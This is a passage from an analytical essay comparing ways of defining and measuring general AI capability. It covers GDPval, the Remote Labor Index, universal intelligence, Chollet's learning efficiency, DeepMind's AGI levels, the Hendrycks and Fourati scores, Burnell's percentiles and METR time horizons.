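The type of product probably matters more. The Remote Labor Index accepted only projects whose results a judge could assess by looking or listening, so it consists largely of multimedia work, which models do less well than text. The models are also handicapped by working on a Linux computer, which can't run Photoshop, so they have to use free alternatives.

Scores also depend on how closely the judges look. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it adjusted the judge until its scores for older models matched those from human judges. The AI judge then gave a score of 17.9 percent to GPT-5.5, nearly three times the score from human judges. Brand and Burnham point out that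 little is known about whether GDPval's judges think like customers or go by superficial qualities. Still, lenient judging could explain only a small part of a gap between 6 and 85 percent.

Even the cost comparison differs between the two tests. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times more cheaply than experts, not counting the time people spend checking the results. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it used the full budget each time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while clients had paid the freelancers an average of about $600.

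Neither set is a fair sample of paid work. Both consist of self-contained tasks in which the model receives complete instructions and delivers its work once, without asking questions or revising. OpenAI says that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. A model could therefore do well on GDPval and still fail Nilsson's test, which requires it to do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham expect that if models score high, people will spend more of their day delegating and checking work.

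Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer to a real job by using tasks their colleagues do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather the context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. This score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with either of the other scores.

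Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because they expect most early AI revenue to come from a few fields. The best model scores 12 percent on their test, which covers chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, among other fields, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection suits an investor, but it measures the value of the work to AI companies, which isn't what Nilsson wanted to measure.

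A newer model can also do worse on one set of tasks while improving on others. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of GDPval, which implies that GPT-6 Astra would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the older model on a test of business workflows, and much higher on ARC-AGI-3.

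OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, compares 19 types of department to look for a link between GDPval and what businesses do. Use of the most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the correlation accounts for about 12 percent of the variation, and with only 19 types of department, chance would produce one at least that strong about 15 percent of the time.

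### All computable environments

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took a different approach in 2007 and removed people from the definition. They described intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, represented by the rule it uses to choose actions. The environment μ, such as a maze or a card game, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every environment a computer program could produce.

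K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment μ, and the environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 11 bits has half that, so simpler environments count more. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another, so an agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

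The formula does not refer to people, their jobs or their scores. It also ranks every pair of agents, which dominance does not. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as infeasible because no agent with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. That objection would be fair if the definition required a minimum score, but it gives every agent a score, however low.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program for each environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, someone would have to check what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones will stop. Anyone who finds a program for an environment knows that K is at most that program's length, but usually can't rule out a shorter one. Testers could use a sample of short programs and cut off those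 that run too long, but the score would then depend on the sample and the cut-off. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they had not produced a practical test.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, the computer for which the programs are written. Suppose that a card game takes 10 bits and a maze takes 20 on one machine, and that these lengths are swapped on another. A card player gets a perfect score in the game and no reward in the maze, while a maze runner does the opposite. Counting only these two environments, the card player scores 1,024 times as much as the maze runner on the first machine and 1/1,024 as much on the second.

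The shortest program for a task can provably differ in length between two such machines by only a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But each bit of difference can double or halve the task's weight, and the translator can be arbitrarily long. Someone could therefore design a reference machine on which chess has one of the shortest programs of all. Choosing a simple, natural machine would prevent this, but people would have to judge what counts as natural.

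Universal intelligence also gives little weight to any environment that people care about. If describing a particular kitchen takes a million bits, the kitchen's weight is 2^(−1,000,000), so a robot could fail there completely with almost no effect on its score. This is sensible for a theory of intelligence in general, but an employer could not use the score to judge whether the robot can work in that kitchen.

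### Learning instead of performance

Chollet argued in 2019 that a list of tasks, however long, measures the wrong thing. Developers can "buy" skill at any task they know about in advance, by programming it in or by supplying enough practice. A chess program shows that its designers were intelligent, or patient. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In rough outline, for each task,

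efficiency = skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it begins the task, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalising is difficult when the test situations differ greatly from those in practice. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million, they are equally skilled, but the first has learned far more efficiently. The first program deserves less credit if its designers built in the rules of a nearly identical game.

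The definition works only if someone can measure the denominator. Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formal version relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Testers instead try to choose tasks for which everyone starts with similar knowledge, and then measure the practice. ARC-AGI-3 does this by counting actions in unfamiliar games, where GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer than the human baseline.

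Whether that makes the model a more efficient learner than a person depends on how we count what each learned before the first move. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train large models on trillions. The model is very inefficient if its training counts as experience. Training could instead count as a prior, comparable to what evolution gave the human brain, but nobody knows how to convert hundreds of millions of years of evolution into words or hours. Comparing the number of actions is therefore informative, but it doesn't settle which learner is more efficient in Chollet's sense.

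Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning because such definitions have an obvious measure, the speed of adapting to a new task. The measure becomes less obvious once it must also account for prior knowledge. A definition based on learning must still specify a range of tasks. Chollet had human-like general intelligence in mind and accepted that this intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense.

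### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think this concession undermines the whole idea of AGI. They argue that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but any good chess program beats him easily, so they consider him good at chess only compared with other people. Bats navigate by echo, which people also cannot do well.

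Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it is circular to call humans general because an educated adult can do a wide range of things, or because people can learn to specialise in anything. They object that both reasons rely on a definition of "general" based on human abilities, which humans automatically meet.

Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

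They are right about the fraction, but it proves less than they suggest. The great majority of possible problems are like memorising an endless table of random numbers, with no pattern to find and no reason to want the answer. The same weakness affects their use of the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and employers do not weight all possible problems equally either.

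Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating on a few tasks than by spreading its energy over many. The robot-hand results described earlier support this argument, since a small program trained on demonstrations did much better than GPT-6 Astra did on its own. But skills overlap. Learning to read, for example, helps with thousands of tasks. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most tasks across 44 occupations, and an internal version helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network. A model built for only one of those purposes would not obviously have done better.

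One proposed replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in what people can do. This is a useful correction to definitions that treat imitating people as the goal, but it still uses human performance as the standard and requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

### Generality relative to a distribution

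Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a related conclusion by mathematics. On this account, the statement "this system is generally intelligent" has no truth value until someone specifies four things: a family of tasks, a distribution that says how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing time and memory. Average performance is then

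G = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

where Π is the performance of agent A on task τ within budget B, and E is the average over tasks drawn from the distribution.

Whether GPT-5.5 can do "most" of an employer's work depends on the distribution of tasks. Suppose the work is a mixture of GDPval tasks and Remote Labor Index projects. Based on its scores on the two benchmarks, the model would produce acceptable work 77 percent of the time if GDPval tasks made up 90 percent of the mixture, and 46 percent of the time if they made up half. It would do most of the work only if they made up more than about 56 percent.

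Majumdar applies the same reasoning to familiar definitions. "Human-level" fails because people differ and there is no standard set of tasks for comparing them. No system can be "able to solve any problem" if that includes problems that no program can solve, and if those are excluded, the definition depends entirely on which problems are left out. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as general, if the change adds tasks from a "cliff set" on which the system fails.

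That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict while barely changing the score. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 percent of tasks and fails at only one kind of task. If that kind makes up 4 percent of the tasks, the system passes with 96 percent, and if it makes up 6 percent, the system fails with 94 percent. When each task is scored from 0 to 1, replacing 2 percent of the tasks can't change the average by more than two percentage points.

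Comparing a machine with people doesn't always require choosing a distribution over tasks. If the machine does at least as well as people on every task in the family, it also does at least as well on average, however often each task comes up. We still have to specify the family, and so far no machine has done at least as well as people on every task in any broad family.

Majumdar's final result is that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is generally intelligent. Similar theorems apply to much simpler properties, such as whether a program will ever crash, but programmers still test their programs and accept that tests can miss something.

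### Why people remain the reference

The best reply to both arguments is that people became the reference because they do nearly all the work a society needs, not because anyone had proved them general. A machine that can do the same tasks can replace them in an office, an army or an AI laboratory. Gubrud's 1997 definition rested on the same idea. Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison, and for many purposes that is the comparison people want.

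The word "general" can have this looser meaning. A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything, and its name doesn't mislead customers. Majumdar's argument only rules out claims that leave out the details. It allows a claim such as "this system does the office tasks in GDPval at least as well as experienced professionals, four times out of five".

Goldfeder and colleagues correctly identify a limit to the practical case for using people as the reference. Some of the most useful things a machine could do are not on any list of human tasks, because people can't do them. A system that could predict how any new drug would act in the body, and do nothing else, would fail every definition based on human breadth, but a drug company would probably prefer it to one that could do its office work.

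## Turning many comparisons into one score

Comparing a machine with people on many tasks produces a long list of separate results, but most readers want a single label or number. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce one, which differ mainly in how they treat a machine that does well on some tasks and poorly on others. A score of 50 percent rarely means that a machine is halfway to human level.

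### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. For each task, performance means the system's rank among adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English, for example, is ranked only against people who are literate and fluent in English. The table gives the five levels, with the paper's examples of narrow systems, which do one task or a small set of tasks.

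| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

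The same levels apply to general systems, but these must perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI", and placed no general system higher. They thought that level 2, "Competent AGI", was closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter better matched level 4.

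The levels only rank systems, so a system at level 2 is not two fifths of the way to level 5. If ability follows a bell curve, the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations, and the step from the 90th to the 99th is about 1.0. The last step, to "superhuman", is larger when more people have the skill. The best of a thousand people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9.

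Even a rating for a narrow task combines several results. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw, although it often gave hands the wrong number of fingers. A tester who scored hands separately would have given it two very different ratings.

### What "most tasks" leaves open

Morris and colleagues assign a general system the level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, but they hesitated to say how many that is. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 percent. In the same passage, however, they wrote that a system can be assumed to have a level if it passes the majority of a future test. They also wrote that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. A system that performs at the competent level on 70 percent of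 tasks would be a Competent AGI by the majority rule but not by the other two. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

The published ratings have changed little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, noted that the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI" on this scale. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), gave the same rating when GPT-5.4 was a current model. Todd wrote that AI was still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. It was also worse at navigating websites, dealing with people trying to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience.

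Todd added that human experts were still better at original research, which is no longer true in parts of mathematics. Whether the newest models count as "Competent" depends on what "most tasks" includes. For example, GPT-5.5's results seem to meet that standard on GDPval but not on the Remote Labor Index.

Probably no human being would qualify as a Competent AGI. An ordinary adult can't draft a contract, write software and speak Portuguese, and half of the people who can do any one of these are below the median for it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. The machine is therefore compared with a different group of people at each task, and "human level" describes the combined abilities of many people.

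According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticised the levels for treating generality as binary. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This is more informative, but some systems can no longer be ranked against each other. If one system does a thousand tasks at the median and another does a hundred at the 99th percentile, neither is ahead in both generality and performance.

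### A score out of 100

Two years later, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025) proposed a percentage score for AGI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, each worth up to ten points, so 100 percent means AGI.

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Researchers developed it by giving many tests to many people and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who are good at remembering stories also tend to be good at remembering lists, so both tests seem to draw on a broad ability to store memories. The theory has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence, or g, at the top.

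| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

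A system earns its points by showing narrower abilities. In general knowledge, for example, it can earn up to two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. GPT-4 scored zero for culture and GPT-5 scored one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but don't set fixed questions. Anyone can test a system with the best available materials and award the points. They accept that different graders may reach different totals.

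GPT-5's ten domain scores add up to 57 percent, the figure in the paper's abstract and table. Some accounts and one passage in the paper give 58 percent, which is probably left over from an earlier count.

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests for this domain include recalling yesterday's grocery list, summarising a film the user showed the model last weekend, and keeping to a format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call the deficit a form of "amnesia" because the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation.

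GPT-5's score of 57 percent means that it gained 57 of the 100 available points. It does not mean that the model is slightly more than halfway to human level, because the remaining 43 points may be harder to gain. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 were for vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, as tested, it could not process images or sound. Adding those inputs is a different kind of progress from learning to reason. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent but could not store memories would be severely impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

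The top of the scale is also higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents mastery of every tested ability, which is more than having a college degree. If a typical graduate scored 80, an invented figure, GPT-5's score would be 71 percent of the graduate's. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

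### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would rank at least as high as GPT-4 with any weights, because it did at least as well in every domain.

The size of GPT-5's score, however, depends on how the domains are weighted. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 percent each, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40 percent equally, the model would score 74. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine domains shared the rest, it would score 44. More extreme weights could produce any score from 0 to 100, because GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and none in another.

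Giving the domains equal weight doesn't give equal weight to the abilities within them. Recognising speech is worth four points, while planning and keeping a musical beat are worth one each. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory counts for 30 percent. If the theory had treated memory as a single broad ability, it would have counted for about 12 percent, and GPT-5's score would have been higher. None of these weights is based on evidence about how much each ability matters in work or daily life.

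Weights matter less if the abilities are positively correlated, as they tend to be in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether this is also true of AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In human studies, this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation between people. If it accounted for all the variation between models, almost any reasonable weights would rank them in the same order.

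On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the sum accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length, it accounted for only 64 percent. The drop suggests that models had become more specialised and that weights mattered more. But with only four models there can be at most three independent components, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually for much more. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

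The earlier figures may also be misleading, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, children's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. A strong common factor among models of different ages therefore doesn't show that they have a single underlying ability.

### Human tests taken by machines

McCarthy's warning about giving IQ tests to computers applies to the Hendrycks score too. GPT-4 earned full marks on the test of working memory in text, which includes remembering and updating short lists of digits, but scored zero for reasoning about new problems. Morris and colleagues warn that researchers should check whether tests from psychology suit computing systems before including them in a test of AGI.

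Speed is the clearest mismatch. One of its ten points is for doing simple sums quickly, which a pocket calculator can do. Others are for reacting quickly to a signal, which for a chatbot depends partly on the server and the network. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties for this reason and recommend measuring it separately. Removing speed would raise GPT-5's Hendrycks score from 57 to 60 percent.

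Another problem is that developers may train a model on questions almost the same as those in the test, which is like a person studying the answers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones. This helps detect memorised answers, but a model may still have practised that type of question far more than any person would.

The zero for memory storage raises the harder question of what counts as part of the machine. A model can keep a long conversation in its working memory, or search a file of notes, and appear to remember last week. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail when the model needs weeks of accumulated context. They want models to learn from new experience as people do, perhaps by adjusting their internal settings.

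This is a sound objection to calling a notes file a human-like memory, but an employer who wants a program to remember a customer's address may not care where the program stores it, and people use notebooks too. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same ones. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a harness that preserves a model's reasoning can greatly change its score. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with such software to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100 percent in every domain. A system with full marks for memory storage and GPT-5's scores on everything else would get 67 overall.

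### Penalising the weakest ability

An average lets a system make up for a complete failure in one domain with high marks in others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence should have no critical weakness, and proposes a score that penalises uneven profiles. It uses a family of averages called the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, this is

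M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much a high score can compensate for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which lets high scores compensate even less. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

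Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90. When p is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores, which are nine tens and a zero, and squares the result. The average is 9, so M is 81. At p = 0.1, M is 35. The geometric mean is 0 because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is 0. M is also 0 for every negative p.

To avoid picking a single exponent, Fourati plots M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1 and divides the area under the curve by the width of the interval. This gives the average height of the curve, about 36 in this example. The table also shows the result if the tenth score is 1 instead of 0, and the scores Fourati reports for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

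| | Nine scores of 100, one of 0 | Nine scores of 100, one of 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 90 | 90 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 63 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 36 | 56 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since one of its domain scores is zero. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the mean from being zero. The result depends on the number chosen, with a millionth of full marks giving about 16 and a millionth of one point giving about 10. The area under the curve is less sensitive to this choice, and with a true zero it would be about 22 instead of 24.

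The area under the curve has a more serious weakness. In the invented profiles, raising the tenth score from 0 to 1 barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it raises the area from 36 to 56. A grader could produce that jump by adding one easy question to the hardest domain. Geometric means make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as mass, but a zero on a test means only that the system failed the questions it was asked.

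Fourati's score also makes 50 percent hard to interpret. A system that scores 50 percent in every domain gets 50 percent overall, but so does a system with nine perfect scores and a tenth between 0 and 1 percent. These systems would be useful for very different things, and it is not clear that either is halfway to general intelligence.

Whether a score should penalise unevenness depends on how the work combines the abilities. If a job has ten steps that each require a different ability, and every step must succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step. A system that always fails at one step never finishes, so a geometric mean of zero is fair. If the work consists of ten separate tasks, the same system can do nine of them, and the arithmetic mean of 90 describes it better. Most jobs are somewhere in between, and staff can often pass a step they can't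 do to someone else.

People also cope with gaps that can reduce their overall score to zero under the stricter means. A mathematician who was born deaf might score zero for hearing, which would make her geometric mean zero however well she did on everything else. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A domain should therefore count as essential only if there is evidence that people or machines can't manage without it.

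Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles, and the 24 percent for GPT-5 is closer to those scores than 58 percent is. But there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree, and the match would disappear if the puzzles were easier. His second example uses 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67 on his measure and 72 on an ordinary average, so the penalty is small when a model has no score close to zero.

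*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a system to pass a threshold in every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, to reach a given level, rather than averaging across abilities. A system's result in each family is its worst over several sets of tests. This resembles the dominance test, with fixed thresholds in place of human scores. The rule prevents strengths in some families from masking a weakness in another, but a system that improves in nine families and stays just below the threshold in the tenth remains at the same level.

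### Placing machines among people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method that produces no total at all. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes producing speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking
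- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list differs considerably from the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, although both groups drew on research into human abilities. Their earlier list has a separate domain for mathematics, which this one treats as a kind of problem solving or knowledge, while this one makes attention and metacognition separate faculties. Averaging scores across each list would therefore give the same abilities different weights.

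Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, representative sample of adults under the same conditions. The questions should be secret so that developers can't train on them, and an independent body should check the results. For each faculty, the testers would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperformed. They should also report how uncertain each result is, because a system can give very different answers to the same question.

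Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for hypothetical systems. They judged the existing tests insufficient, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also invited the public to design tests for five abilities in a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests.

On this scale, a score of 50 percent means that the system beats half the sample, not that it is halfway to the top. On a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1, more than four times as much. A developer making steady progress could see the percentile rise quickly at first and then slow down. Once a system has beaten everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise, however much the system improves.

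Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half that the system matches differs from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If every pair of faculties had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would be. A system could therefore fall short of this version of human level and still have a better profile than most of the people in the sample.

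## Human working time and difficulty scales as units

Percentages and percentiles can rank AI systems, but they don't show how far apart the systems are. Moravec had a unit for computing power, MIPS, but none for ability. Researchers have since tried to create one. METR measures a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. Others estimate the difficulty of each task from test results and place the systems on the same scale as the tasks.

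### METR's time horizon

A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the system works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests people and AI systems on the same tasks. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that checks the result. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The AI system then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people, and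 METR's staff check the results for cheating.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks with about four human attempts at each. METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the system's results:

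ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the system's chance of success, so p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. The fit gives each system its own α and β. A higher α means better odds at every task length, and β shows how much the odds fall each time the length doubles.

At a 50 percent chance the odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so log₂ t₅₀ = α/β. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so log₂ t₈₀ = (α − 1.386)/β. Subtracting one from the other gives the conversion between the two horizons:

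t₅₀ ÷ t₈₀ = 2^(1.386/β)

For OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, METR's time horizons are 137 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio is about 5.5, which makes β about 0.565 and α about 4.01. Each doubling of the task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. On the curve, GPT-5 has a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99 percent chance only at tasks that take a person half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

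A system with an even chance of success at two-hour tasks tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 systems. A system's attempts at a task all had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. Giving a system another try therefore helps less than one would expect from the curve.

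### Results from 2025 and 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model at the time. The revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports about 110 minutes for a later model and that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table adds later figures. METR changed its tasks and analysis over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

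| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

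In September, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, had given GPT-6 Astra a lower figure of 12 hours at 50 percent success, less than a third of a working week, and 70 minutes at 80 percent. These were probably another model's figures, because METR's chart then ended with Claude Mythos, added in May, and 12 hours matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

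Faisal gives no 80 percent figure for GPT-6 Astra, and the 50 percent figure alone isn't enough to calculate one. If a working week is 40 hours and the model's curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its 80 percent horizon would be about seven hours. With the flatter curve that Huxiu's two figures imply, it would be about four hours.

### Whose hours

METR measures task length by the time skilled outsiders take. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without the background a regular team member would have. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If regular employees could do the two-hour tasks in 30 minutes, a system with a two-hour horizon would have a half-hour horizon when measured against them.

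Skilled people also differ in how long they take on the same task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time hardly depends on this, because making every person twice as slow doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It could change more if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check from the public data.

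METR leaves out people who fail a task when it estimates how long the task takes, much as ARC Prize takes the median of only those who finish a level. A task that one expert solves in an hour and three others never solve therefore counts as a one-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

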